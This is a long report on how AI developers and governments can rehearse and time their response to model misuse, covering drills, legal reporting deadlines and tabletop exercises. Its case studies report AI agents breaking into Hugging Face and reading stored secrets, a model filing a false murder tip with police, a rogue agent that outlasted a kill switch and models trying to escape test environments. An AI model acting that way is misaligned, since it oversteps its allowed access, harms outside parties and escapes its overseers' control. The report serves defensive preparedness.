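Slow updating probably mattered more than the six hours lost through Chainguard's decision. In mid-November, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers still lacked the fix, according to figures from the security firm Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). An embargo lets careful organisations update together, but it doesn't protect servers whose owners never read the announcement. Before its next critical fixes, on 19 November, the PHP team repeated the steps that had worked, announcing the time in advance and withholding the technical details. This time it also said that only unusual configurations were at risk.

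The incident might have been easier to handle if PHP's developers had acted sooner. One of them noticed signs of the first flaw in 2024, but the team couldn't agree on which of several fixes to use. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026) reports that the team now plans to pass such problems to its leadership earlier. It also reports that a warning Japan's prime minister posted on social media helped engineers persuade executives who had never heard of PHP. An AI developer that needs its customers to accept an interruption might likewise ask a minister to explain why.

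### Telling a rival

An AI developer that warns its competitors has fewer recipients to worry about than PHP did, but they are the companies it least wants to tell about its weaknesses. The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members signed an agreement in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. This is an improvement on phoning a former colleague, but it doesn't guarantee that a member will answer at three in the morning. A gang can also move to a developer outside the forum.

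Lawyers worry about antitrust law, which restricts what competitors may agree among themselves. If Ostrand and its rival decided together to cut off the security firm with the nine innocent accounts, the firm could accuse its two main suppliers of organising a boycott. Ostrand would be safer describing the suspicious pattern and letting the rival check its own logs and make its own decision. They should keep prices, customer lists and launch dates out of the conversation, even though a launch date may seem relevant when somebody asks how long the older model will be available.

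In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange signs of a cyber threat for security purposes. But the law was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress then revived it only for short periods, so the duty lawyer needs to know whether it is in force. Because the exemption is for cyber threats, it may not cover a warning that somebody is using several companies' models to design a pathogen.

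At 10:35 in the Ostrand exercise, a customer reports that the jailbreak works on a rival's model. A cautious lawyer who is asked only then whether antitrust law allows the company to share details with the rival will probably say no, or ask for a day to think. A one-page agreement, signed in advance, could list what the security teams may exchange without asking a lawyer. If the real rival takes part in the exercise, the players can also find out whether the description they send is specific enough for the rival to search for. "A jailbreak involving role-play", for example, would match too much of the rival's traffic to be useful.

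### The government's two exercises

AI companies and the US government practised sharing information in 2024. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings government agencies and companies together to plan for cyberattacks, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with industry on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts met for four hours on 13 June at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, according to CISA. OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon's cloud service took part, as did the FBI, the NSA and the Defense Department. Anthropic and Google don't appear on the published list, but it ends with "other leading technology firms". Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand observed, CyberScoop (2024) reported.

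The organisers simulated a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, and the participants worked through who would tell whom. *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (Axios, 2024) reports that some participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. CISA's announcement includes ten approving statements from companies but doesn't describe anything that went wrong. Perhaps the organisers kept any failures for a private report, which would be normal. But we can't tell from the public record whether any company held back information that another needed.

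A second exercise later that year added companies that use AI to run critical infrastructure, and it tested a draft of the playbook that the first had helped to shape. CISA has published the scenarios from the exercises. Its page on the series, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, also sets out what the organisers wanted to learn from an incident that unfolds in several stages. Participants had to consider:

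- what information they could share, and what they needed from others;
- how their own company would respond at each stage;
- where company and government plans fell short, both during the incident and afterwards.

These are good subjects for a first discussion, but an exercise that only explores them would be hard to fail. A later exercise could set a test, such as whether an AI company can get a usable description of the attack to a power company within an hour.

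The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025, asks companies to voluntarily tell CISA what happened, how they noticed it, which AI systems it affected, what technical traces the attackers left and how they have responded. A company that filled in these details during an exercise would quickly find out which ones only one engineer knows.

The playbook mainly covers attacks on AI systems, such as someone stealing a model or tampering with its data. It also applies to part of a misuse emergency, because a jailbreak is a weakness in an AI system and CISA also collects traces of ordinary cyberattacks. It is much less useful to a developer whose model is helping someone make a biological weapon, because the people who most need to know work in public health and law enforcement.

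It is unclear whether the series has continued. CISA's page listed only the two 2024 exercises when an archive saved it in 2025, but that doesn't rule out another in 2026. The subject was still on the government's agenda in July 2025, when the White House's AI Action Plan called for CISA's general incident playbooks to take account of AI, and for a new centre where companies could share information about threats to AI security.

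### Legal deadlines and an emergency measured in hours

Participation in CISA's scheme is voluntary. Some reports to government are compulsory, and their deadlines vary from a day to more than two weeks.

| Rule | When it applies | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since 1 January 2026 | 24 hours |
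| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | To companies that have signed | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | To companies that have signed | 5 days |
| EU code, death | To companies that have signed | 10 days |
| EU code, other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | To companies that have signed | 15 days |

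None of these would have helped the hospital in Ostrand's exercise, where the suspicious requests had almost stopped by two hours and 20 minutes after the first alert. The Paris Peace Forum cites a review of more than 750 serious incidents in which the fastest intruders took a median of 72 minutes to go from first access to stealing data. New York gives companies 72 hours to report, so a company that files on time could be telling the authorities about an attack that finished two days earlier.

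Only California's 24-hour rule comes close to an emergency timetable, and even that is best treated as the latest acceptable time. The other deadlines are reasonable for their purpose of letting governments learn about incidents and spot patterns. A developer can meet both needs by separating the urgent call from the formal report. The commander has someone phone the agency that can help, with whatever facts the company has confirmed, and a lawyer prepares the report afterwards.

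SB 53's definitions may not cover the hospital attack. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a reportable "critical safety incident" includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury that results from tampering with a model's weights or losing control of it. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The gang is directing the work and has attacked one hospital, so Ostrand could plausibly conclude that California requires no report. The shorter deadline doesn't change this, because it applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

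An exercise can show whether the lawyers notice this and what they do next. The worst outcome would be that the duty lawyer correctly says no law requires a report, and the team takes that to mean it needn't call anyone.

IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists four things that New York will require in the formal report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A lawyer could draft this in 20 minutes during an exercise, and evaluators could then check each sentence against the ground truth. They should look especially for guesses that the lawyer has stated as facts, because a regulator may rely on them.

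The developer also needs to know who will receive its report. In California, the report goes to the Office of Emergency Services, which handles disasters. In New York, according to Davis Polk, a new office within the Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and may accept federal rules as an alternative standard for reporting. Neither is the obvious place to call for help if a ransom note arrives at night, so the emergency contact list should also include the police and the national cyber agency.

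Reports of critical safety incidents are exempt from requests under California's public records law, according to the summary attached to the California Legislature's *SB 53*. A journalist can't obtain Ostrand's report just by asking the state for it, which removes one reason to say as little as possible. The exemption doesn't settle whether a hospital that sues Ostrand could get the same facts through a court.

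### Exchanging plans before the emergency

Many of these problems arise because organisations learn one another's plans only during the emergency. Mengesha proposes that they exchange them in advance, through the registry of responses described earlier. He wants each filing to explain how the organisation would decide as well as what it would do. Two organisations with the same trigger can still act hours apart if one needs its board's approval.

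For the hospital scenario, Ostrand might file a statement that it would withdraw its model for up to two hours. The ambulance service would say that its dispatch software depends on the model, and the cloud company would say that it acts only on a written request from a named person. The agency might say that it would order a withdrawal if it heard nothing within 90 minutes. Anyone who read the four statements together would see at least two problems and could start fixing them without bringing people together for an exercise.

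Mengesha supports the idea partly with experiments on climate cooperation, in which people pay into a common fund to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the danger threshold is, contributions collapse, even among those who would prefer to cooperate. He thinks AI companies are in a similar position, because each is unsure what the others regard as dangerous and what they would do about it. The comparison is plausible, though the players, unlike AI companies, aren't selling competing products.

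The filings would be useful to attackers too, so Mengesha would let many people read the scenarios but restrict access to the responses. He also recognises that organisations could file impressive plans that they have neither the staff nor the intention to carry out, or could mistake filing for being prepared. One of his remedies is a bond that a company would forfeit if its trigger occurred and it failed to act. This could easily backfire, because a company that stands to lose money over a precise trigger will write a vague one, which defeats the purpose of the registry.

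Mengesha's more modest version seems a better place to start. It needs scenarios, regular tabletop exercises, willing organisations and a body to review their filings, and it could begin in one country or one industry. He argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, and that the participants' procedures must be compatible but need not be identical.

Even a very small exercise could have helped the PHP Foundation. Before sending out the fix, it could have asked all the recipients what they would do if the secret began to leak. If Chainguard had replied that it would publish at once, the Foundation would have had time to argue against this, agree on an earlier date for everyone, or send Chainguard the fix last.

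## Testing speed with live drills

Asking other organisations what they would do is easy, but it doesn't reveal how long they would take. In a tabletop exercise, an engineer says "we'd revoke their access," and the step takes five seconds. In a real incident, the engineer on call may run into problems that nobody knew to raise in the discussion, such as a tool that can't handle more than 20 accounts at a time or that only a manager has permission to use.

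Hugging Face had a problem like this in July 2026, while investigating the break-in that turned out to be the work of OpenAI's agents. Staff tried to analyse the attack logs with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model run on their own machines, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. In any tabletop exercise, a plan to have a model read the logs would have sounded fine. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and check a model for this job before they need it.

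A startup had to pause its testing after a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*.

### A clock on each stage

Evaluators should time each stage of the response separately, because a developer can't tell from the total time what to repair. They need to agree beforehand on what ends each stage. The decision stage, for example, ends when the engineer receives the order, which may be ten minutes after the commander announces it on a call the engineer hasn't joined.

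In a hypothetical case, a gang uses a model to launch 200 attacks an hour on small businesses. Timing starts with the first attack, before anyone at the developer has noticed.

| Stage | What ends it | Minutes | Running total | Attacks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | An analyst opens the alert | 40 | 40 | 133 |
| Declare | The analyst declares an incident and the commander answers | 55 | 95 | 317 |
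| Decide | An engineer receives the order to block the gang | 70 | 165 | 550 |
| Carry out | The block takes effect | 30 | 195 | 650 |
| Confirm | Test requests fail on every route to the model | 25 | 220 | 650, if the block works |

The gang has 195 minutes, enough for 650 attacks at 200 an hour. If the developer cuts the decision from 70 minutes to 10, the gang has 135 minutes and makes 450 attacks, 200 fewer. Making the block instantaneous would prevent only 100 attacks. Engineers might still prefer to work on the block, because building a faster tool is easier than agreeing on who may use it.

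A developer can shorten a decision by making most of it in advance. Besides letting the commander tighten filters alone, it can let software act first. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier for the company's internal tests that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. An automatic block on a single suspicious account could work similarly. Few companies would let software withdraw a whole model from customers, so people still have to practise making that decision.

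The evaluators should count how many honest customers the block cuts off, as well as how many minutes it takes. They should also treat the figure of 650 as a rough guide, because a real gang may speed up when it sees accounts disappearing.

Confirmation limits the damage when a block is incomplete. Teams may be tempted to skip it because it adds no attacks to the count if the block works. Suppose the engineers have missed one route, through a partner's app, that carries a quarter of the attacks, so the gang continues at 50 an hour. A check 25 minutes later limits the extra damage to about 21 attacks, while waiting eight hours to check allows 400.

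Evaluators should time notification separately, alongside the other parts of the response. If the commander personally phones a victim, an agency and a rival before ordering the block, and each call takes 12 minutes, the calls delay the block by 36 minutes and allow 120 more attacks. A colleague could instead start phoning when the commander takes charge at minute 95. The first victim would then hear by minute 107, almost an hour and a half before the block takes effect, and could disconnect the affected machines in the meantime. The evaluators should also watch where the caller gets the facts. If the caller keeps interrupting the analyst who is tracing the gang, the calls will slow the tracing.

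### The slowest runs

A company that repeats the drill will probably report its median time, the middle result when the times are in order. Suppose it has run 11 drills, and the times from the first attack to a working block were 95, 100, 110, 120, 125, 135, 140, 150, 160, 410 and 600 minutes. The median is 135 minutes, but the average is 195. At 200 attacks an hour, the median run allows 450 attacks and the slowest allows 2,000. The slowest two runs account for nearly half the attacks in all 11.

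Making each of the nine ordinary runs ten minutes faster would prevent 300 attacks in total. Cutting only the 600-minute run, to 160 minutes, would prevent almost 1,500. The ordinary runs are slow for many small reasons, while a ten-hour run usually has a single large cause, such as a rota that listed somebody who had left the company.

A few drills are likely to miss the worst responses. If one response in ten goes badly wrong, a company that holds five drills has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing none of the bad ones. It would need 29 drills to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Staging 29 full emergencies is impractical, but a company could easily phone the duty commander 29 times in a year or ban a test account every week.

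A company should also schedule drills at inconvenient times, because attackers choose those times. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the repairs it announced afterwards included an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. A company that holds drills only on weekday mornings could have an excellent median response time without knowing whether its weekend alerts work.

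### How technology companies practise on live systems

Software companies have for years tested their systems by deliberately causing failures. In this practice, called fault injection or chaos engineering, engineers predict how a system will respond to a small failure and then cause that failure in the live service. Netflix popularised it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to fix any problems. Careful teams begin with a small share of traffic and stop if customers see too many errors.

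These experiments mostly test software. Google's Disaster Recovery Testing, or DiRT, also tests people and their procedures, so it is a better model for an emergency exercise. Google's reliability engineers founded it in 2006, according to *Google DiRT*, a chapter of an O'Reilly book on chaos engineering. In an early test, in 2007, the imagined disaster was zombies in a data centre. Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, said in *Google Vs. Zombies* (Claburn, 2013) that the test became less about the machines and more about the staff because zombies go after people.

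Krishnan's own account, *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012), describes an annual event that lasts several days and takes up hundreds of employees' time. The organisers shut down real systems and stop key experts and managers from helping. Tom Limoncelli, a Google engineer who went through the exercise, called it a "week of hell" in Everything Sysadmin's *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google* (2012) and noted that the organisers give little or no notice.

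In one exercise, Google simulated an earthquake near its Californian headquarters by taking down a data centre. Some teams got around the outage by moving services to their own workstations. The organisers then disconnected the headquarters too, since an earthquake would have hit both sites, and those services failed. The data centre outage had also broken the login systems in ways that few people had expected, which locked most teams out of their workstations.

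Written procedures also failed in Google's drills. The company had an emergency communications plan, but in the first DiRT exercise only one person found it and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people did so the next time, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40 callers. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and the other participants heard hold music. During a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre needed to buy a large amount of diesel without their usual approvers. They didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so they found a colleague who was willing to put a six-figure sum on a personal credit card.

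Krishnan ran the programme she describes, and she doesn't report how long each response took. Her account is strong evidence that live tests reveal faults people miss when reading a plan. It is weaker evidence that the tests made Google respond faster, although the jump from one caller to more than 100 is encouraging.

Google also had rules to limit the damage:

- Experts from several teams review every test, and each test has a plan for undoing it.
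- Engineers can try a new test in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system, though the copy may differ from the real one.
- A service whose team already knows it would fail can opt out, but Google counts it as having failed. No service can claim a pass without taking the test.
- A central command post follows all the tests under way, and its staff can reverse a test or repair whatever it has broken.

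Even so, DiRT has caused accidental outages and some lost revenue. Krishnan advises companies to start with small, safe tests, because even useless ones get teams used to taking part. She also thinks teams should test routine failures all year and save the big event for problems that involve several teams. For an AI developer, that would mean measuring how long account bans take every week and how long a full response takes perhaps once a year.

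### Three drills for an AI developer

An AI developer can adapt this method, but it has to set limits before the drill starts. The rules should list the systems that staff may touch, the customers they must leave alone and the most harm the company will accept. They should also name who can stop the drill, including everyone taking part. A controller should have a tested way to undo each change without help from the players.

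| Drill | Clock starts | Clock stops | Limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted misuse pattern | A test account sends its first suspicious request | Staff have blocked every planted account | A controller approves each ban before it takes effect |
| A return to an older model | The commander gives the order | Test requests on every route reach the older model | 1% of traffic for ten minutes, without safety-critical customers |
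| A night-time call to a government contact | The developer dials | Somebody with authority to act calls back | The agency has agreed to the drill, and the caller begins with the word "exercise" |

For the first drill, the controllers open accounts that imitate a gang and send requests with the dangerous content removed. An engineer can unintentionally weaken the drill by adding a rule that helps the monitoring recognise these requests, because the drill then tests only how quickly people react to an alert. To test detection as well, the controllers have to copy the behaviour of a past attacker and leave the existing monitoring unchanged. They can then reduce the number of requests with each drill, from 200 an hour to 50 and then to ten, until nobody notices them.

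As in the Ostrand exercise, some of the suspicious accounts should belong to an innocent security firm, so that a team can't get the best time by banning every account. Afterwards, the controllers need to remove the invented traffic from the company's abuse statistics.

The rollback drill is riskier because it affects paying customers. In a service that handles six million requests an hour, a ten-minute trial on 1% of the traffic changes the answers to about 10,000 requests. That seems acceptable if the developer has warned its customers that such trials happen. But a small trial can't show whether the company has enough machines ready to run the older model for everyone. Engineers can test that by sending the older model a copy of the full traffic and discarding its answers.

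At 200 attacks an hour, a company that took 12 hours to complete a rollback, the limit set by the standard in the Future of Life Institute's survey, would allow 2,400 attacks. Its own target should therefore be much shorter.

Calling the government is the easiest drill to run and perhaps the most neglected. The caller should ask for something specific, such as the name of the person who could seize a server that night, and timing should continue until the caller gets an answer. Reaching an answering machine or a duty officer who promises to pass on the message doesn't count. The agency should also call the developer on another night, since in June the government made the urgent call to Anthropic.

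The organisers can tell staff that a drill will happen at some point in the next three months, for example, and give the exact time to only a handful of people. One of those people has to be senior enough to take over if something goes wrong. It would also be useful to run the same drill once with notice and once without, because the difference in response time is roughly how long the company takes to reach its staff.

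### Drills mistaken for real events

On 13 January 2018, people across Hawaii received a phone alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency was holding a no-notice drill at a change of shift. A Federal Communications Commission investigation found that the recorded message for the drill began and ended with the word "exercise" but also included the sentence "This is not a drill." An employee sent the real alert and later claimed to have believed the message. The agency hadn't prepared a correction, and people waited 38 minutes for one to reach their phones.

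An AI developer's drill could cause similar confusion on a smaller scale. An official who misses the word "exercise" might brief a minister, or a cloud company might cut off real customers. The controllers should read the whole script aloud beforehand and remove anything that contradicts the label. They should also have ready a correction and a list of everyone who may have heard the message.

Staff can mistake a real emergency for a drill. If a company holds 12 no-notice drills a year and has one real emergency, an engineer who gets a call at 3am would be right to think it is probably a drill. The company can keep that guess from affecting the response by having staff respond to both in the same way. During a drill, a controller steps in just before any action that would hurt customers.

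Staff can also mistake a real attack for part of the drill. If the controllers planted 40 accounts and the analyst reports 43, the controllers should pause the drill until someone has explained the other three.

Frequent night-time drills tire staff, and tired people make mistakes in real emergencies. The company should give participants the next morning off and avoid ranking them by speed. An analyst who expects a bad score for a false alarm will wait for more evidence before declaring an incident, which adds to the longest delays.

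### Two response times from 2026

Few real response times at AI developers are public. Unusually exact dates are available for two incidents in the summer of 2026, but in both, a company's model did something unintended during the company's own testing, and no one was misusing it. These incidents can show how quickly a developer notices a problem, stops it and tells the people affected, but not how it copes with a human attacker who changes tactics.

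OpenAI published the times for the Hugging Face incident in a technical report. In the other incident, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The dates for that incident come mainly from a police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic and the Philadelphia police |
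|---|---|---|
| The outside organisation is affected | 11 July | 18 July |
| The developer notices something wrong | 19 July, 12:03 UTC | 28 September |
| It acts to stop the cause | 19 July, from 17:37 UTC | After the discovery, at a time not made public |
| It tells the organisation | 20 July | 7 October |
| It tells the public | 21 July | 9 October |
| From the first effect to telling the organisation | 9 days | 81 days |

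The OpenAI alert came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, in OpenAI's systems.

How slow OpenAI looks depends on when the count starts. A Tom's Hardware headline said it took ten days to tell Hugging Face, counting from the weekend of the break-in. Counting from the alert on 19 July, it took about a day. Both measures are fair. The first covers the whole delay, which mattered to Hugging Face, and the second covers the only part that the people on duty that Sunday could affect.

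There is also a case for starting the drill earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had raised an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test of OpenAI's models, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The monitoring had worked, but OpenAI lost time because of that decision. Knowing that a test was under way may have made a real problem look harmless, as knowing about a drill can.

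OpenAI got another chance on 5 July, when responders discovered that an internal software server had been taken over, and they shut it down. They rebuilt it, fixing some of its weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, agents reached the public internet through the rebuilt server. Responders had failed to confirm that the repair worked, and the invented gang would have exploited that failure in the same way.

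OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It is now defining severity levels that require staff to escalate and specifying who may pause a test. A drill could check these changes by replaying the 27 June alert to a team that doesn't know what happened next.

The two companies also held different parts of the evidence for several days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether OpenAI's own data was safe. They made the connection on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. Two organisations could rehearse this by giving each team half of an invented set of traces and timing how long the teams take to match the traces.

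At 11:27pm on 18 July, while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description. Its instructions ruled out logging in, giving personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators, so it did little damage, but the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

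The delay was closer to 12 weeks, and Anthropic didn't know about the tip for 72 of the 81 days. Faster decisions could have shortened only the last nine days, between finding the tip and telling the police. Anthropic may have wanted to investigate first, but a detective working from a false lead would have needed to know within hours. Anthropic could have covered that possibility with a short call on 28 September and sent the details later.

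After the discovery, Anthropic ended the automated test that had produced the tip and added another check for future tests. It has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

In another case, which did involve people using a model without permission, Anthropic acted much faster once it knew about the problem. In April 2026, someone outside the company reported that contractors at firms that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. But this access had been available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's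 most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The contractors took no model weights or customer data.

A drill that began with the outside report would have measured a response time of 90 minutes, which is excellent. To test for the delay of weeks before that report, Anthropic would have had to plant an unauthorised key of its own and wait to see whether anyone noticed.

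## What happened when governments faced a model misused for cyberattacks

A developer that can block a gang in ten minutes may still have to deal with a government that needs days to agree on what is happening, or one that orders a shutdown before the developer has finished its checks. Ministers have far wider powers than a company, and they usually know much less about the model. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation in California, has put officials in this position in short tabletop exercises about AI crises. In RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, it says it has run hundreds of them. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.)

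Two sets of exercises in this style are the most directly relevant to misuse. In three European exercises, officials played the cabinet of a country that had paid for a model criminals were now using for cyberattacks. In four American exercises, the players faced a deadly cyberattack without knowing who or what had caused it.

### How a Day After exercise works

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which 10 to 16 people play the most senior members of the US National Security Council at a meeting. The standard version takes two hours, and players don't have to prepare. A facilitator plays the national security adviser, who has called the meeting. Players speak for their department but needn't imitate its real head. The crisis happens 12 to 18 months in the future, and except where the scenario differs, players assume that politics and technology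 are much as they are today.

In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on intelligence reports and public news, and answers questions. The players discuss their goals, consider options from their imaginary staff and agree on advice for the president. In the second turn, the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and the players repeat the process. The facilitator then asks what they now think of their first decisions. In some runs, the players also work backwards to identify what someone could have done to prevent the crisis or make it less severe.

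Throughout the session, notetakers record the questions the discussion depended on, the capabilities the players wished they had, and the plans they wished someone had written. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

This exercise differs from Ostrand's, which had a time limit that the team could miss. Smith and colleagues argue that games are useful for exploring a problem when nobody yet knows which factors matter. A government without a plan also has little to test. Players can discover that they have no escalation threshold (a condition agreed in advance that moves an incident to a higher level of authority), but not how long their ministries would take to act on one. They also have little time for detail, since two hours shared equally among 16 players gives each seven and a half minutes to speak, before allowing for briefings.

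The format requires few enough resources to repeat often. RAND has published several more *Infinite Potential* reports. Its study of loss of control draws on 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026, and its study of Europe draws on 17.

One weakness is that RAND writes both turns in advance, so the attacker can't respond to what the players decide. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tried to solve this by having an AI agent play China in the game described in *Red Kraken*. While the American side defended a wide range of targets, the agent attacked unprotected logistics software, including the data planners used to schedule cargo. A developer could similarly use an agent to play a gang that changes tactics after every ban.

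### Three cabinets and FlowGPT

RAND Europe developed the European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The exercises drew on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published the findings in July in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

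The organisers ran the exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. Their government had funded and publicly backed the developer of FlowGPT, a fictional advanced model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival model appeared that was just as capable and had few safeguards. Its weights were open, so its developer couldn't withdraw it.

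The first turn is close to the emergency Ostrand rehearsed, but the players are in the cabinet room and can't see the logs.

The officials had trouble deciding whether they were in a national crisis because there was no agreed threshold for one. A ransomware attack on one town hall is routine work for a cyber agency, but several hundred attacks in a week might not be. Shamir and colleagues report that the players spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it.

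That debate does more harm when attacks are growing quickly. Suppose a country's cyber agency can handle 100 serious attacks a day, and attacks start at ten a day and double every three days. They reach 40 a day on day six and about 100 on day ten. If ministers start to argue on day ten and need three days to agree, they will face about 200 attacks a day when they act. If they have agreed beforehand to meet when attacks reach 40 a day, the same three-day argument ends on day nine, while the agency can still handle the attacks.

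Ministers would do better to set the threshold by counting things they can observe, such as attacks of any kind or hospitals that have stopped admitting patients, than by counting "AI-enabled attacks". Victims can rarely tell whether a model was involved, so a count of AI-enabled attacks might never reach the limit. A developer's report of misuse could lower the limit, say from 40 attacks to 20, because it gives ministers a reason to expect attacks to keep increasing. The threshold should trigger a meeting and not a shutdown, so that a false alarm takes up only an hour of the ministers' time.

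The players had no trustworthy way to judge for themselves how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they had to rely on its developer's voluntary risk assessments, which might have been biased, and on whatever else the company chose to tell them. They wanted government experts who could evaluate models independently, and regular information from developers.

Governments would need both independent tests and the logs, because testers can find out what a model can do, but only the logs show what a gang has done with it. Britain has gone furthest on testing. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the AI Security Institute published its own tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic announcing the model. Two days later the government wrote to business leaders about the danger. By contrast, the EU's AI Office still hadn't filled the post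 of lead scientific adviser, which it had advertised in late 2024.

Even a study finished in six days would come too late to help with an attack already under way, so a government needs the results before the emergency. Anthropic also hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so the institute presumably needed the company's help to test it. A cabinet facing FlowGPT couldn't count on that help from a developer worried about its own future.

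Once the attack has begun, officials mostly need a few facts from the developer's logs. An agreement signed in advance could require the developer to report within two hours how many accounts the criminals control, which routes to the model they are using and which of those it has closed. The government could check part of this against victims' reports. If the developer says it blocked the criminals at noon, but new victims find freshly written attack code at three, then the block has failed or the criminals have another model.

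The players' government had presented FlowGPT's developer as a national champion and a strategic asset. To act against it, they would have had to admit a failure of oversight and accept the political and economic consequences. This made it more dangerous for them to depend on the company's own account, because a minister who has praised a company in public has a motive to believe its reassurances.

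In June 2026, the US government acted against Anthropic the day after White House officials heard about the Fable 5 bypass. Arguably, it moved too fast and had no reason to protect the company. A government that has invested in a developer is more likely to move too slowly.

Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to obtain information. This is a good idea because a ministry can write reporting duties into a grant while the developer still wants the money. But the minister who signed the grant may be the least willing to enforce them. The government could leave enforcement to a minister who had no part in the funding, and let the minister who signed the grant argue for the developer. To test this, the organisers could give one player a copy of the speech in which that player announced the funding a year earlier. The evaluators would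 watch whether the rest of the cabinet waits for that player's consent.

The officials needed other countries' help because the criminals and the models crossed borders, but negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They also had to decide how widely to share intelligence about the attacks. Sharing it with only a few trusted countries makes a leak less likely, but sharing it broadly, even with potential adversaries, reaches more of the possible victims and may be the only way to gain access to a server in a country outside the trusted group.

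They wanted international arrangements that could start working quickly. A treaty could provide these, but even a list of duty officers and an agreed form for the first message would help. The exercises probably understate the difficulty, because each involved officials from only one country, so German ministers, for example, never had to wait for French ministers to call back. The organisers could run all three sessions on the same morning, connected by telephone, and time how long the three cabinets take to agree on one joint measure.

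National agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players couldn't tell where help was most urgent. Their proposals included restricting access to FlowGPT and simulating attacks on critical systems to find the weak ones. They also concluded that giving specific, practical information to the organisations most at risk was more useful than issuing a general warning or saying nothing. This is consistent with the order in which Ostrand would make its calls.

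The players in all three countries also discussed how to use the crisis to get money and political support for lasting preparations. This suits the end of the exercise, when the players look back, but a cabinet on the first day of a real attack would probably have more urgent priorities.

### When there is no longer a company to call

The rival open-weight model in the second turn took away most of the government's leverage. The table compares what the cabinet could achieve against each model.

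| Measure | Against FlowGPT | Against the open-weight rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the criminals' accounts | Stops them until they open new ones | They need no account |
| Tighten the filters | Blocks the requests that the developer knows about | Criminals can remove the safeguards from their own copy |
| Demand the logs | Shows what the criminals asked for | The developer has no logs of private copies |
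| Withdraw the model | Ends its use | Stops downloads from the official site, but existing copies still work |
| Strengthen hospitals and power companies | Makes attacks less damaging | Does the same |
| Seize servers and arrest suspects | Disrupts the gang | Does the same |

The last two measures work in both turns, but they take longest to prepare. A government can order a company to restrict its model within an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to replace an old computer system. A cabinet that spends the whole first turn controlling FlowGPT will therefore have little prepared for the second.

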